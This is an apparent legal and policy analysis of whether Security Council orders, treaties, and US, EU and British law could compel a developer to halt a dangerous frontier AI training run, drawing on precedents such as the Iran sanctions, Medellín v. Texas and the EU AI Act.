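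In August 2025 Britain, France and Germany used a procedure in resolution 2231 known as snapback. Once they had complained of serious non-performance by Iran, the old sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A resolution to do so won only four votes. The sanctions and the order to suspend enrichment came back at the end of September. Iran, Russia and China rejected the procedure as void. In November Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said that Iran was not enriching uranium because its sites had been attacked. If so, bombing had stopped enrichment about three months before the legal duty to suspend it returned. The sanctions rest on Article 41, which does not authorise force.

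The United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. After two wars, nobody can say how much of any restraint in Iran's programme comes from the Council's order.

This history does not show that requests are better than orders at stopping dangerous work, because the Council issued its order only after the voluntary halt had failed, when Iran had more to lose by stopping and less to gain. A fair comparison would require knowing what Iran would have done in 2006 if it had received only another request. The history does show that a state can defy a Chapter VII decision for years while the activity grows, and that the duty on suppliers may achieve more than the duty on the target, though it would do less against a developer that already has its chips.

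A Council order may also come too late. The Council's first binding demand came 310 days after the Board's finding of a breach. At that pace, an order following the finding of 9 April 2027 would come on 13 February 2028, eight months after the training run had ended. The Council can move much faster when the permanent members agree. On the day Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990, the Council demanded that it withdraw.

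### North Korea

North Korea froze its plutonium production for about eight years under a 1994 deal with the United States, with inspectors watching, though it was also secretly pursuing uranium enrichment. It tested a nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006. Five days later the Security Council ordered it to abandon its nuclear weapons and suspend its ballistic missile programme. North Korea carried out five more nuclear tests by September 2017.

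In April 2018, shortly before a summit with President Trump, Kim Jong Un announced an end to nuclear and long-range missile tests. He presented this as his own choice, but the Council had also greatly tightened sanctions the year before. The pause on long-range missile tests lasted until 2022. In May of that year, China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, and in 2024 Russia vetoed renewing the expert panel that monitored existing sanctions. North Korea's duties remained in force, but the states that had imposed them no longer agreed on enforcement.

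### The veto

The Council needs nine votes to adopt an order, and any permanent member can block it by voting against. Abstaining does not block an order, as the International Court of Justice accepted in its Namibia opinion. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends ways to settle it under Chapter VI, but this rule does not extend to Chapter VII. So the United States could veto an order to stop a training run in Texas, and China, Britain and France could do the same for runs on their own territory.

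A veto has a small political consequence. Since 2022, the General Assembly has met to debate each veto within ten working days. When the Council is deadlocked, the Assembly can also recommend that states act.

The permanent members could give up the veto in advance, as they did with snapback, by adopting a resolution that obliges every state to halt a run within 72 hours of a trigger finding by a named expert body. The duty would arise without another vote, so a host state could not veto it. The resolution would need to set an expiry date for each halt. Otherwise China could keep an American run stopped indefinitely by vetoing the end of the halt, and the United States could do the same to a Chinese run. The permanent members accepted snapback in 2015 for sanctions on Iran, but they would be much less willing to accept a similar mechanism for their own companies.

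The Council would more plausibly use Chapter VII after a deal between Washington and Beijing. If the two agreed on a limit, the Council could extend it to the other 191 UN members without waiting for ratifications. This could stop a developer from moving to the Gulf to avoid the limit. The permanent members also negotiated resolution 1540 among themselves for months before showing a draft to the elected members.

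### What governments told the Council in 2026

Governments' statements in the Council do not suggest that such a deal is near. Britain convened the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States held the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that at another such meeting in September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI".

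France convened the meeting of 23 September 2026, the first to focus on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems. Four outsiders briefed the Council. They were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel on AI. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) quoted Bengio's warning that the Council faced "an unprecedented threat".

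Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026), a report by China's state news agency, described proposals from Amodei, Altman, Bengio and Delangue. Amodei wanted narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to assess frontier models and verify commitments. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and said that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they could keep them safe. Bengio and Delangue pressed for better disclosure of incidents. Governments could adopt all of these proposals without a Chapter VII decision, but shared tests and verification would give the Council much better evidence on which to base such a decision.

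Kratsios answered that worries about controlling AI were "not a reason to pause its further development", according to *Heads of artificial intelligence firms tell UN Security Council*, an Associated Press report carried by KSL. He also warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation noted. If the United States holds to this position, it will veto any order to stop an American training run.

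China's ambassador, Fu Cong, was friendlier to the UN but did not ask for Council orders either. Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026) reported Fu's call for better regulation, emergency response and cooperation across borders, with the UN as the main channel for governing AI. Fu also defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology, criticised exclusive technological blocs, and invited other countries to join an intergovernmental organisation for AI cooperation that China had set up in Shanghai. A framework built on broad consensus would fit these statements much better than a Council order against a Chinese developer.

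Russia's deputy ambassador, Alexander Repkin, was more direct, saying that states should decide on AI controls at the national level and that international dialogue must rest on consensus, according to another Xinhua report, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and create a global mechanism. Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, also wanted a single set of global standards, but planned to pursue them through the G20, which Britain chairs in 2027 and which cannot bind anyone.

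The Council discussed technology again on 24 November, in an open debate on resolving conflicts. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026) reported that Secretary-General António Guterres called for common baselines for frontier systems and a multilateral framework with "credible and independent oversight". Neither meeting led to an order. In Xinhua's *中方强调应妥善使用和治理新兴科技* (2026), Fu again said that AI must stay under human control, but warned governments against stretching the idea of national security and putting up technological barriers. China could use the same argument against a Council ban on chip sales to a developer that refused to stop training.

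## Reaching developers through United States law

A treaty or a Security Council decision could oblige the United States to halt a training run, but a federal official would still need authority under American law to make the company stop. Suppose the developer in the running example is American, its data centre is in Texas, and the United States has joined a treaty containing the invented clause about biological weapons. The Agency makes its finding on 9 April 2027, and the government has 72 hours to ensure that training stops. The State Department receives the notice but has no power over data centres.

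### When a treaty is law in an American court

The US Constitution makes treaties, like federal statutes, part of "the supreme Law of the Land", but courts apply only some treaties directly. A self-executing treaty, as ASIL explains, creates rights that courts can enforce without further legislation. Other treaties bind the United States towards foreign governments, but courts cannot enforce them until Congress passes a law to implement them.

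The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Medellin v. Texas* (2008). A Texas court had sentenced José Ernesto Medellín, a Mexican national, to death for murder. The authorities had not told him that he could ask his consulate for help, although a treaty on consular relations required them to. Mexico took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which ruled in 2004 that 51 Mexicans were entitled to a fresh review of their convictions and sentences, even if state rules barred such claims as too late. In 2005, President George W. Bush instructed state courts to comply.

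The Supreme Court held that neither the ICJ's judgment nor the president's instruction bound Texas, which executed Medellín that August. The majority accepted that the judgment bound the United States internationally. But in the UN Charter each member only "undertakes to comply" with the ICJ's decisions, which the majority read as a promise that its political branches would act later. The Charter's sole remedy for non-compliance is an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. Automatic enforcement would have removed the option of not complying. The president could not make the judgment binding on Texas either, because turning a treaty of this kind into domestic law is up to Congress.

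Three justices dissented. Justice Breyer argued that the majority was looking for wording that treaties rarely contain, because countries differ in how they bring treaties into domestic law, and that its approach put dozens of similar American commitments in doubt. The objection is fair, but the majority's approach is the law, and a government lawyer would have to apply it on 9 April.

The invented clause would very probably fail the test, because "Each Party shall ensure that developers stop" is an instruction to governments, much like "undertakes to comply". Negotiators could write "developers shall stop" instead, and the Senate could approve the treaty on the understanding that courts would apply it directly. The Supreme Court left this possible when it accepted that a promise to obey an international ruling can be a treaty obligation like any other. However, the Senate often attaches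 declarations that a treaty is not self-executing, and lawyers generally agree that a treaty cannot create a federal crime or spend public money by itself.

A Security Council decision would meet the same obstacle. In *Diggs v. Richardson* (1976), campaigners relied on a Council resolution to try to stop American officials from dealing with South Africa over sealskins from Namibia. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, held that the resolution was addressed to governments and that private parties could not enforce it.

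### The methyl bromide case

Thirty years later, the same appeals court considered a decision much closer to a trigger finding. Farmers inject methyl bromide, a gas that damages the ozone layer, into soil to kill pests before planting. The Montreal Protocol required developed countries to stop producing and consuming it by 2005, except to the extent that the parties "decide to permit" it for critical uses.

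The United States asked for an exemption of about 10,000 tonnes. The parties deadlocked in November 2003, but at a special meeting the following March they agreed to allow it 8,942 tonnes for 2005. Of that, 7,659 tonnes could be newly produced, and the rest had to come from existing stocks. Each country with an exemption was also supposed to take its stocks into account and apply criteria the parties had agreed earlier, which allowed new production only if stocks could not meet the need and users had taken every feasible step to reduce that need.

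The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) then authorised the full 7,659 tonnes of new production and let other users draw on the stocks. The evidence suggested that the American stockpile was at least as large as the whole exemption. An environmental group sued, and the D.C. Circuit decided the case in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006).

The group argued, with good support from the statute, that the parties' decisions set the limits of the EPA's authority. The Clean Air Act lets the EPA grant exemptions only "to the extent consistent with the Montreal Protocol", and the Protocol leaves the exemptions to the parties. The EPA replied that it had kept to the agreed quantities and that everything else in the decisions was "hortatory", meaning that it only encouraged action.

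The court ruled that the decisions were "not 'law' within the meaning of the Clean Air Act" and that federal courts could not enforce them. Nothing in the Protocol made the parties' later agreements binding in domestic courts. The decisions also did not interpret any unclear words in the treaty, because it contained no conditions on critical uses to interpret. The court called the provision an "agreement to agree". It compared the case to an imaginary treaty on saving fuel whose members later agree on a speed limit of 45 miles per hour. The judges thought nobody would say that this later agreement had changed American law.

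This reading reflected a constitutional concern. If the decisions were law, the court reasoned, Congress had either given law-making power to an international body or allowed others to amend a treaty without the president's signature and the Senate's approval. The judges avoided ruling on whether Congress has the power to do this by interpreting the decisions as political commitments for governments to enforce through negotiation.

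Judge Edwards concurred but emphasised how narrow the decision was. He wrote that it did not settle whether the United States must obey a tribunal whose rulings it has promised in advance to accept. Two years later, in *Medellín*, the Supreme Court answered much of that question for ICJ rulings.

### The argument over delegation

A lawyer who had served on the American delegation when the parties made these decisions criticized the ruling in Opinio Juris' *NRDC v. EPA* (2006). The lawyer could not recall anyone suggesting that the decisions entirely lacked legal force, and asked why they could not bind the United States internationally even if its courts could not enforce them. This is the stronger view of international law. The Supreme Court showed in *Medellín* that a court can refuse to enforce a decision without treating it as merely a political promise.

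There is also a tension within the ruling. The Protocol banned methyl bromide unless the parties decided otherwise, so the EPA could allow 7,659 tonnes only because of the decision that the court refused to treat as law. The judges could more easily have defended a distinction between the quantity, which the treaty told the parties to set, and the extra conditions, which it did not mention.

Scholars had been arguing about the constitutional point for some years. Julian Ku warned in a 2000 article, which the court cited, that handing federal power to international organisations weakens accountability because voters can't remove the officials who use it. Curtis Bradley proposed in 2003 that courts should presume such bodies' decisions are not self-executing, leaving Congress to decide case by case whether to give them domestic effect. But Edward Swaine argued in *The Constitutionality of International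 Delegations* (2004), which the court also cited, that the usual constitutional objections are weaker than they look and that sharing power with international bodies can help disperse it, which is one of the Constitution's aims.

American courts have rarely struck down delegations of power within the United States. Congress may give an agency wide discretion if it supplies an "intelligible principle" to guide the agency, and the Supreme Court kept that lenient test in 2025. Delegating to a foreign body raises further problems, because the Constitution limits who may exercise significant federal authority, and the president neither appoints the body's members nor can dismiss them.

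Since the *Brig Aurora* case in 1813, the Supreme Court has allowed Congress to pass laws that take effect only when someone establishes a certain fact. In that case, the fact was whether Britain or France had stopped violating American neutral trade, and President Madison declared it by proclamation. Congress could likewise forbid a training run as soon as the Agency finds that the model has a listed capability. The Agency's finding would activate a duty imposed by Congress rather than order the developer to stop. The precedent is imperfect because it involved a finding by an American president, not an international committee. A vague trigger such as "unacceptable risk" would also make the Agency's finding look like a policy choice rather than a fact.

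### Statutes that connect international decisions to domestic orders

Congress has already solved a version of this problem for drugs. Under 21 U.S.C. 811(d)(1), if treaties in force on 27 October 1970 require the United States to control a drug, the Attorney General "shall issue an order" controlling it, and may do so without the scientific findings and hearings that the statute normally requires. The provision covers only treaties in force on that date, but the UN Commission on Narcotic Drugs can still add drugs to those treaties' lists, which can start the process without a new act of Congress.

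An American official still issues the order and chooses which of the five domestic schedules best fulfils the obligation. In 2018, the Drug Enforcement Administration used this power to place a newly approved epilepsy medicine derived from cannabis in the least restrictive schedule. Health officials had asked it to revisit the classification if the treaty ever stopped requiring control. The treaty thus required control of a drug that the ordinary domestic criteria might have left uncontrolled.

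The rules for the later psychotropics convention are more cautious. When the Commission is considering a new substance, the health department must invite public comments and then make a recommendation that binds the American delegate. Companies can therefore comment before the international decision, while they can still influence it. After the decision, officials first check whether existing controls are enough. If those controls are not enough, and the ordinary domestic procedure is unfinished by the treaty deadline, the Attorney General must issue a temporary order that meets the minimum obligation.

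For AI, the best features to copy are the word "shall" and the clause that excuses the official from making the findings again. Without that clause, a US agency would need to repeat the Agency's evaluation before acting, and 60 days might not be enough. A court would examine the evidence for a halt more closely than the evidence for a drug order, because a halt would stop one company's main project, while a drug order governs how thousands of people handle a substance.

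Under section 5 of the UN Participation Act of 1945, when the Security Council has decided on measures under Article 41, the president "may" regulate or prohibit economic relations and communications between foreign countries or their nationals and the United States. President Johnson used this power in the 1960s to carry out sanctions on the white-minority government of Rhodesia. But in 1971 Congress voted to allow imports of Rhodesian chrome, in breach of those sanctions. The D.C. Circuit held the next year that Congress could override the treaty duty. Imports continued until Congress reversed itself in 1977.

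Section 5 is much better suited to stopping AI training abroad than in the United States. The president could use it to cut off chip sales to a foreign developer that the Council had ordered to stop. For a training run in Texas, the government would have to find a foreign connection, such as a payment to an overseas supplier, and blocking that payment would not shut down computers the developer already owns. Section 5 would also require the Council's order to rest on Article 41, so temporary measures under Article 40 would not be enough.

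The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998 shows how Congress can bring private companies under a treaty. The act makes developing or possessing a chemical weapon a crime, lets the government seek an injunction against preparations for the crime, and allows international inspectors into private plants. If the owner refuses, officials can ask a judge for a warrant. To protect American interests, the act also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds, bars samples from leaving the country for analysis, and allows companies to sue the United States if inspectors leak their trade secrets. Developers would want similar protection for model weights, but a presidential right to refuse inspections could leave the Agency without the evidence it needs for a finding.

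In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the criminal part of the Act against a woman who spread irritating chemicals on a rival's door handle and letterbox. The Supreme Court read the Act narrowly and threw out the conviction because Congress had not clearly meant to cover such a local crime. A statute meant to cover private training runs should therefore do so explicitly.

### Powers a president could try today

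If Congress had passed no implementing law by 9 April, the administration would have to look for authority in older statutes. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency block or prohibit dealings in property in which a foreigner has an interest. In February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the Act does not authorise tariffs. The majority held that the Act's wording on regulating imports does not include a power to tax.

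The tariff ruling leaves the power to prohibit transactions in place, so it does not directly rule out a halt. The bigger difficulty is that the threat must come at least substantially from outside the United States. A president could point to foreign investors in the developer, or to the danger that foreign spies would steal the model. The developer would answer that the investors own shares in the company rather than its computers, and that the danger comes from its own work in Texas. Three justices in the tariff majority also relied on the major questions doctrine, which requires clear authority from Congress for measures of great economic importance. They would probably apply it if a president used a law about foreign property to close down a leading AI project.

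The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president give defence contracts priority and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" for national defence. In 2023, President Biden used the Act to order developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations, a much weaker requirement than stopping them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

One suggestive precedent dates from October 1942, when the War Production Board closed most American gold mines to free miners and equipment for copper and other war metals. It used an allocation power worded much like the one in the 1950 Act. By analogy, a president might assign a developer's chips to government work, such as testing the dangerous model or building defences against it, which would stop the training as a side effect. The analogy is weaker if the president only wants the chips to stand idle, because that would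 not allocate them to any use. Most of the Act's powers also lapse unless Congress renews them.

Export controls can keep advanced chips from foreign buyers. They can also cover model weights sent abroad and technical information shared with foreign staff inside the United States. The Commerce Department could therefore use them to slow and complicate an American company's training run. The same law lets the department restrict American citizens' support for biological weapons programmes, wherever the work takes place. Applying that restriction to a general-purpose model because it might someday help an amateur make a biological weapon would require a very broad reading of the rule. None of these powers clearly lets officials stop an American company from training at home with its own chips and American staff.

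An administration could also ask the developer to stop, or threaten its government contracts. Companies sometimes act without an order. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reported that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models that month, and that leading AI executives signed a voluntary accord on frontier safety with President Trump on 29 September. A developer that agreed with the finding might comply within the hour, but the government would need legal power to stop one that disagreed.

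### State laws and bills in Congress

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is similar. Neither gives an official the power to halt training. An early draft of the New York law would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the developer could have kept training it. SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have come closer to providing for a halt, because it required developers to be able to shut down their training runs.

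According to Lau and colleagues, Florida took another approach and asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. Such an order could in principle stop training, but a state lawsuit would be a slow and unpredictable way for the United States to keep a promise with a 72-hour deadline.

Of the bills in Congress, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create the most developed power to halt training. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed it on 23 July with cosponsors from both parties, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Such a risk must involve more than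 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

The Secretary could act first on a preliminary determination. If the danger left no time for warning, a provisional order served on 9 April would take effect that day and lapse by 24 May. To extend the halt, the Secretary would have to replace the provisional order with a final one, which needs written findings and lasts up to 90 days. Each renewal would need a new finding based on the facts at the time. The developer would have ten days from the provisional order to request a hearing. The Secretary would bear the burden of proof and have to decide within 30 days of the request.

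The civil fines are serious but might not be enough alone to deter a developer. At $10 million a day, a developer that ignored the order from 9 April until the run ended on 8 June could face about $600 million in fines, which a company might consider worth paying for the most valuable models. The threat of a court injunction, and of ten years in prison for wilful violations, would be a stronger deterrent.

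The bill gives international findings no role. The Secretary could treat one as evidence but would be free to disagree with it, and under the bill the Secretary "may" issue an order, whereas the treaty would require one. A developer could also argue that a half-trained model falls outside the definition of a frontier model, which refers to a model that "was trained" with more than 10²⁶ operations and that someone has made available or used in commerce. A court would probably reject this argument because the Secretary's power expressly covers development, but Congress could remove the doubt with a few words.

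Another clause would complicate any later treaty. Unless another law expressly referred to Section 8, that section would be the only means by which anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. If the bill passed, a statute implementing the treaty would have to include that reference, and a president could hardly rely on the UN Participation Act to impose such a restriction. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) adds that the bill would override closely related state laws, naming those of California and New York and a similar one in Illinois.

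The AI Kill Switch Act is less clearly about training. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security require the "slow down or shutdown" of any system capable of catastrophic damage, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). That wording fits a running system better than one still in training. The Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model* reports that penalties could reach $20 million per violation.

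Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a statute that would halt training without requiring any finding. Under the bill, as its sponsors summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had working rules and a process for reviewing models. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. The agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities at every stage of their life cycle. Individuals who broke the rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies could face a "corporate death penalty".

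The Sanders–Casar bill would make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence, but the summary of the bill contains no mechanism for carrying out an international body's findings. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. An earlier Sanders bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), would stop the construction of new data centres but allow training to continue in existing ones.

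Even the milder bills have struggled. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that eleven AI bills had cleared committee by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Republican senators also blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. Any bill that has not passed by 3 January 2027 will lapse with this Congress, and its sponsors will have to start again.

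### The developer's lawsuit

A developer facing a halt would very likely go to court the same day. Its lawyers would probably begin with a free speech claim. Courts have held that computer code can be speech, and the company could argue that training is how it creates a product that generates speech. It would also argue that the government was suppressing the model because of the content it might produce.

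The government would reply that it was regulating a dangerous activity, not an opinion. In 2001, a federal appeals court upheld limits on software for copying DVDs because the limits were aimed at what the code did. In January 2025, the Supreme Court applied a fairly lenient test when it upheld the law forcing TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or see it banned. A halt based on a model's ability to carry out AI research would fit this reasoning well. A halt based on a model's ability to help with biological weapons would be harder to defend, since the danger lies partly in the information the model provides. But in 2010 the Supreme Court applied a demanding test to a ban on giving expert advice to terrorist groups and still upheld it. The developer's speech claim is respectable, but the government should usually win if it has solid evidence of the capability.

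The property claim rests on the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. A halt would leave very expensive chips idle, but in 1958 the Supreme Court denied compensation to the owners of the gold mines closed in 1942 because the government had not taken over the mines. In 2002 it held that a 32-month ban on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. A pause of a few months would be easier to defend than a permanent ban. Confiscating chips or deleting the model would give the developer a much stronger claim. Even a successful takings claim normally leads to payment, not permission to resume training.

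Due process is likely to be the developer's best argument, particularly if it never saw the Agency's evidence. In an emergency, the government can act before holding a hearing. The Supreme Court accepted this in 1981 for orders closing dangerous surface mines, because the owners could get a prompt hearing afterwards. But in 2014 the D.C. Circuit ruled that a Chinese-owned company ordered to sell its wind farms was entitled to see the unclassified evidence against it and respond. A secret international evaluation that no American official could explain would be vulnerable to challenge under that ruling, so the Agency would have to share its test results, perhaps with the dangerous biological details removed.

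### What an implementing statute would need

Congress could borrow the central command from drug law:

> Within 24 hours of receiving a trigger finding under the Treaty, the Secretary of Commerce shall order the developer to stop training the model, without making any further finding of danger.

The word "shall" removes the Secretary's discretion, and the last phrase prevents a second evaluation. A president could still object to the finding through the treaty's procedures, but would have no ground in domestic law for delaying action on it. To reduce the constitutional risk, Congress should list the capabilities in the statute. If the Agency later added another, the statute could delay the domestic duty until Congress or a named official accepted the addition. The public could comment at that stage, as it does for psychotropic drugs, well before any company had a training run at stake.

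Congress could also plan for the possibility that courts strike down the automatic effect of an international finding. When it made the decisions of international trade panels under the North American Free Trade Agreement binding on American officials, it added a fallback that would let the president accept those decisions if courts ruled that they could not bind automatically. A similar clause in an AI statute would still let the president order a halt, but would not require it.

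The statute would need to cover everyone who could keep the training going. The FRONTIER Act is a useful guide, because its orders bind affiliates, successors and anyone who knowingly helps, and extend to models derived from the forbidden one. An AI statute should also name cloud providers and forbid American companies from moving the run abroad. Officials would need a right to enter data centres, with a fast way to get a warrant, and enough technical staff to tell whether the computers had stopped. Fines should rise with the cost of the training run, since a fixed sum large enough to deter a small firm may not deter a large one.

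Congress could give the developer a hearing within days, access to the evidence, and review by a single court. The order should stay in force during the review unless the court suspends it. The judge could decide whether the Agency had made the finding, whether officials had named the right model, and whether the developer had a fair chance to respond. If the judge could also reconsider the science from scratch, the finding would no longer be conclusive in practice. But a statute that barred every challenge to the science would expose the government to the due process claim it is most likely to lose.

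Somebody outside the government may need to enforce the Secretary's duty. The environmental group in the methyl bromide case could sue because experts had estimated how many of its members would develop skin cancer. A citizen would find it much harder to prove a personal injury from an unfinished AI model, and writing a right to sue into the statute would not solve that problem. Congress could instead require the Secretary to report within a day why he or she had not issued an order, and cut off federal contracts with the developer until the Secretary issued one. A later Congress could still repeal the whole arrangement even if the treaty continued to require the halt, as the imports of Rhodesian chrome showed.

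## Reaching developers through European Union, British and Chinese law

Suppose the data centre is in France, Britain or China instead of Texas. The finding still comes on 9 April 2027, the host state still has 72 hours to stop the training, and the run would still finish on 8 June. Officials in each country would need a different law to make the developer stop, and some would have no law that lets them do so.

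### How the European Union turns sanctions into law

All 27 EU member states belong to the UN, though the EU itself does not, and they carry out most Security Council sanctions together. Their governments first adopt a foreign policy decision, which must be unanimous, and then a regulation under Article 215 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which needs only a qualified majority. EU regulations are directly applicable, so they bind people and companies throughout the EU without a vote in any national parliament. National authorities enforce them, and national law sets the penalties. Since May 2025, an EU directive has required member states to set the maximum fine for the worst breaches by companies at no less than 5% of worldwide turnover or €40 million.

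The time the EU takes to implement Security Council measures varies widely. The Council imposed sanctions on Libya on 26 February 2011, and the EU adopted its regulation four days later. After the Council ordered Iran to suspend enrichment on 23 December 2006, the EU took 117 days. When UN sanctions on Iran returned in September 2025, the EU restored its own within two days, largely by reviving old texts. If the Council ordered a halt to training on 9 April 2027, the EU would adopt a regulation by 13 April if it moved as quickly as it did on Libya. If it took as long as it did after the 2006 order on Iran, it would adopt one on 4 August, eight weeks after the end of the training run.

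Article 215 is better suited to reaching a foreign developer than a French one. It covers economic relations with countries outside the EU and restrictive measures against particular people and companies. The EU could freeze a French developer's money and forbid anyone to supply it with computing, but it has never used the article to order a European company to stop a piece of work. France could also block the foreign policy decision that the article requires, although it would then breach the UN Charter. Since the *Kadi* judgment of 2008, EU courts have been able to annul a regulation made under the article if it violates fundamental rights.

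This route would not be open if the finding came under a treaty without a Security Council decision. A treaty that the EU joins binds EU institutions and member states, but EU courts apply a clause directly only if it is clear and needs no further measure to implement it. The invented clause requires each party to ensure that developers stop, so officials would still have to find a legal power to stop them.

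### The AI Act, from alert to fine

They would probably look first to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. It has special rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Only the AI Office, part of the European Commission, can enforce these rules (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Its enforcement powers have applied since 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 90*, a copy of the Act's provision on scientific warnings.

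The Act's scientific panel has 60 independent members, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. Under *Article 90*, as published by the European Commission, the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level. A simple majority of members must agree, under the rules reprinted in SpringLex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025). The panel could use the international Agency's finding as evidence. But the alert is only a recommendation, because the Commission "may" use its powers in response but does not have to.

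The Commission's next step would be to evaluate the model, which the European Commission's *Article 92* allows after an alert. The article also lets the Commission request access to the model, including its source code. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), evaluators may receive everything the developer's own employees can access, including the model's weights, and the Commission can make the developer switch off any logging that would record the evaluators' tests. These rules have been in force since 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

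If the evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, the Commission may request mitigation under the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may also request that the developer restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a developer that doesn't comply. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to PPC Land's *EU draft reveals how Brussels will probe and fine AI model providers*. A developer with a turnover of €50 billion could face a fine of up to €1.5 billion.

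The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but did not change these powers. The Commission's consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendments to Article 92 or Article 93.

A fine would come slowly. The developer must have at least 21 days to answer the Commission's preliminary findings, so even if those went out on 9 April, no fine could follow before early May. Under the implementing regulation, the Commission can act faster in urgent cases by ordering interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. But it must first make a prima facie finding that the developer has infringed the Act, and a developer that tested its model properly and reported the alarming result might not have. The developer could also argue that the Commission had given itself a power that Articles 90 to 93 do not mention.

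The larger difficulty for a halt is that the Act is mostly about products. It applies to companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market, and Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before that point. However, Article 55 requires providers of the most capable models to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from "development". The most likely reading of the two together is that a developer that sells a model in the EU must have managed its risks during training, and can be fined later if it did not. The Commission would have much weaker grounds for stopping the training of a model that nobody has yet offered for sale. If the developer kept the model for its own use, as it might with one that can carry out AI research, the Act might never apply.

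The Commission has a better case for requiring a pause when a developer continues training a model that is already on the market, because the pause could then count as mitigation. It could also act against the Texan developer from the previous section by keeping the finished model out of the EU, though that would cost the company sales without stopping the training run.

The Commission could have more power over a developer that was willing to cooperate. Under Article 93, the AI Office may begin a "structured dialogue" with the company, and the Commission can make any mitigation commitments the company offers legally binding. A developer that promised in April to pause could therefore be in legal trouble if it changed its mind in May. Article 93 would not bind a developer that refused to promise, and the French government would need a French law to stop such a developer.

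### Britain: an old power for the Security Council and none for a treaty

British ministers make treaties, but only Parliament can change the law, so the courts will not enforce rights under a treaty that Parliament has not enacted. The House of Lords, then the highest court, applied this rule in the International Tin Council case of 1989. Ratification alone would therefore give no British official any power over a data centre. Ministers must usually put a treaty before Parliament for 21 sitting days before they ratify it, and the House of Commons can keep postponing ratification.

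The United Nations Act 1946 gives the British government a standing power to carry out Security Council decisions. When the Council calls on Britain to apply measures under Article 41 of the Charter, the government can make an Order in Council, a form of legislation that the monarch approves on ministers' advice. The order may contain whatever appears "necessary or expedient" to apply the measures effectively, including criminal penalties, and some past orders carried up to seven years in prison. In *Ahmed v HM Treasury* in 2010, the Supreme Court limited how far such orders can intrude on basic rights. Ministers must lay the order before Parliament, but they do not have to wait for a vote.

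Britain could issue an order against a training run within days of a Security Council decision, as it did against trade with Iraq in August 1990. The Council would have to act under Article 41 of the UN Charter, because the United Nations Act 1946 does not cover provisional measures under Article 40. For ordinary sanctions, ministers now mostly use the Sanctions and Anti-Money Laundering Act 2018, which also lets them act before Parliament votes.

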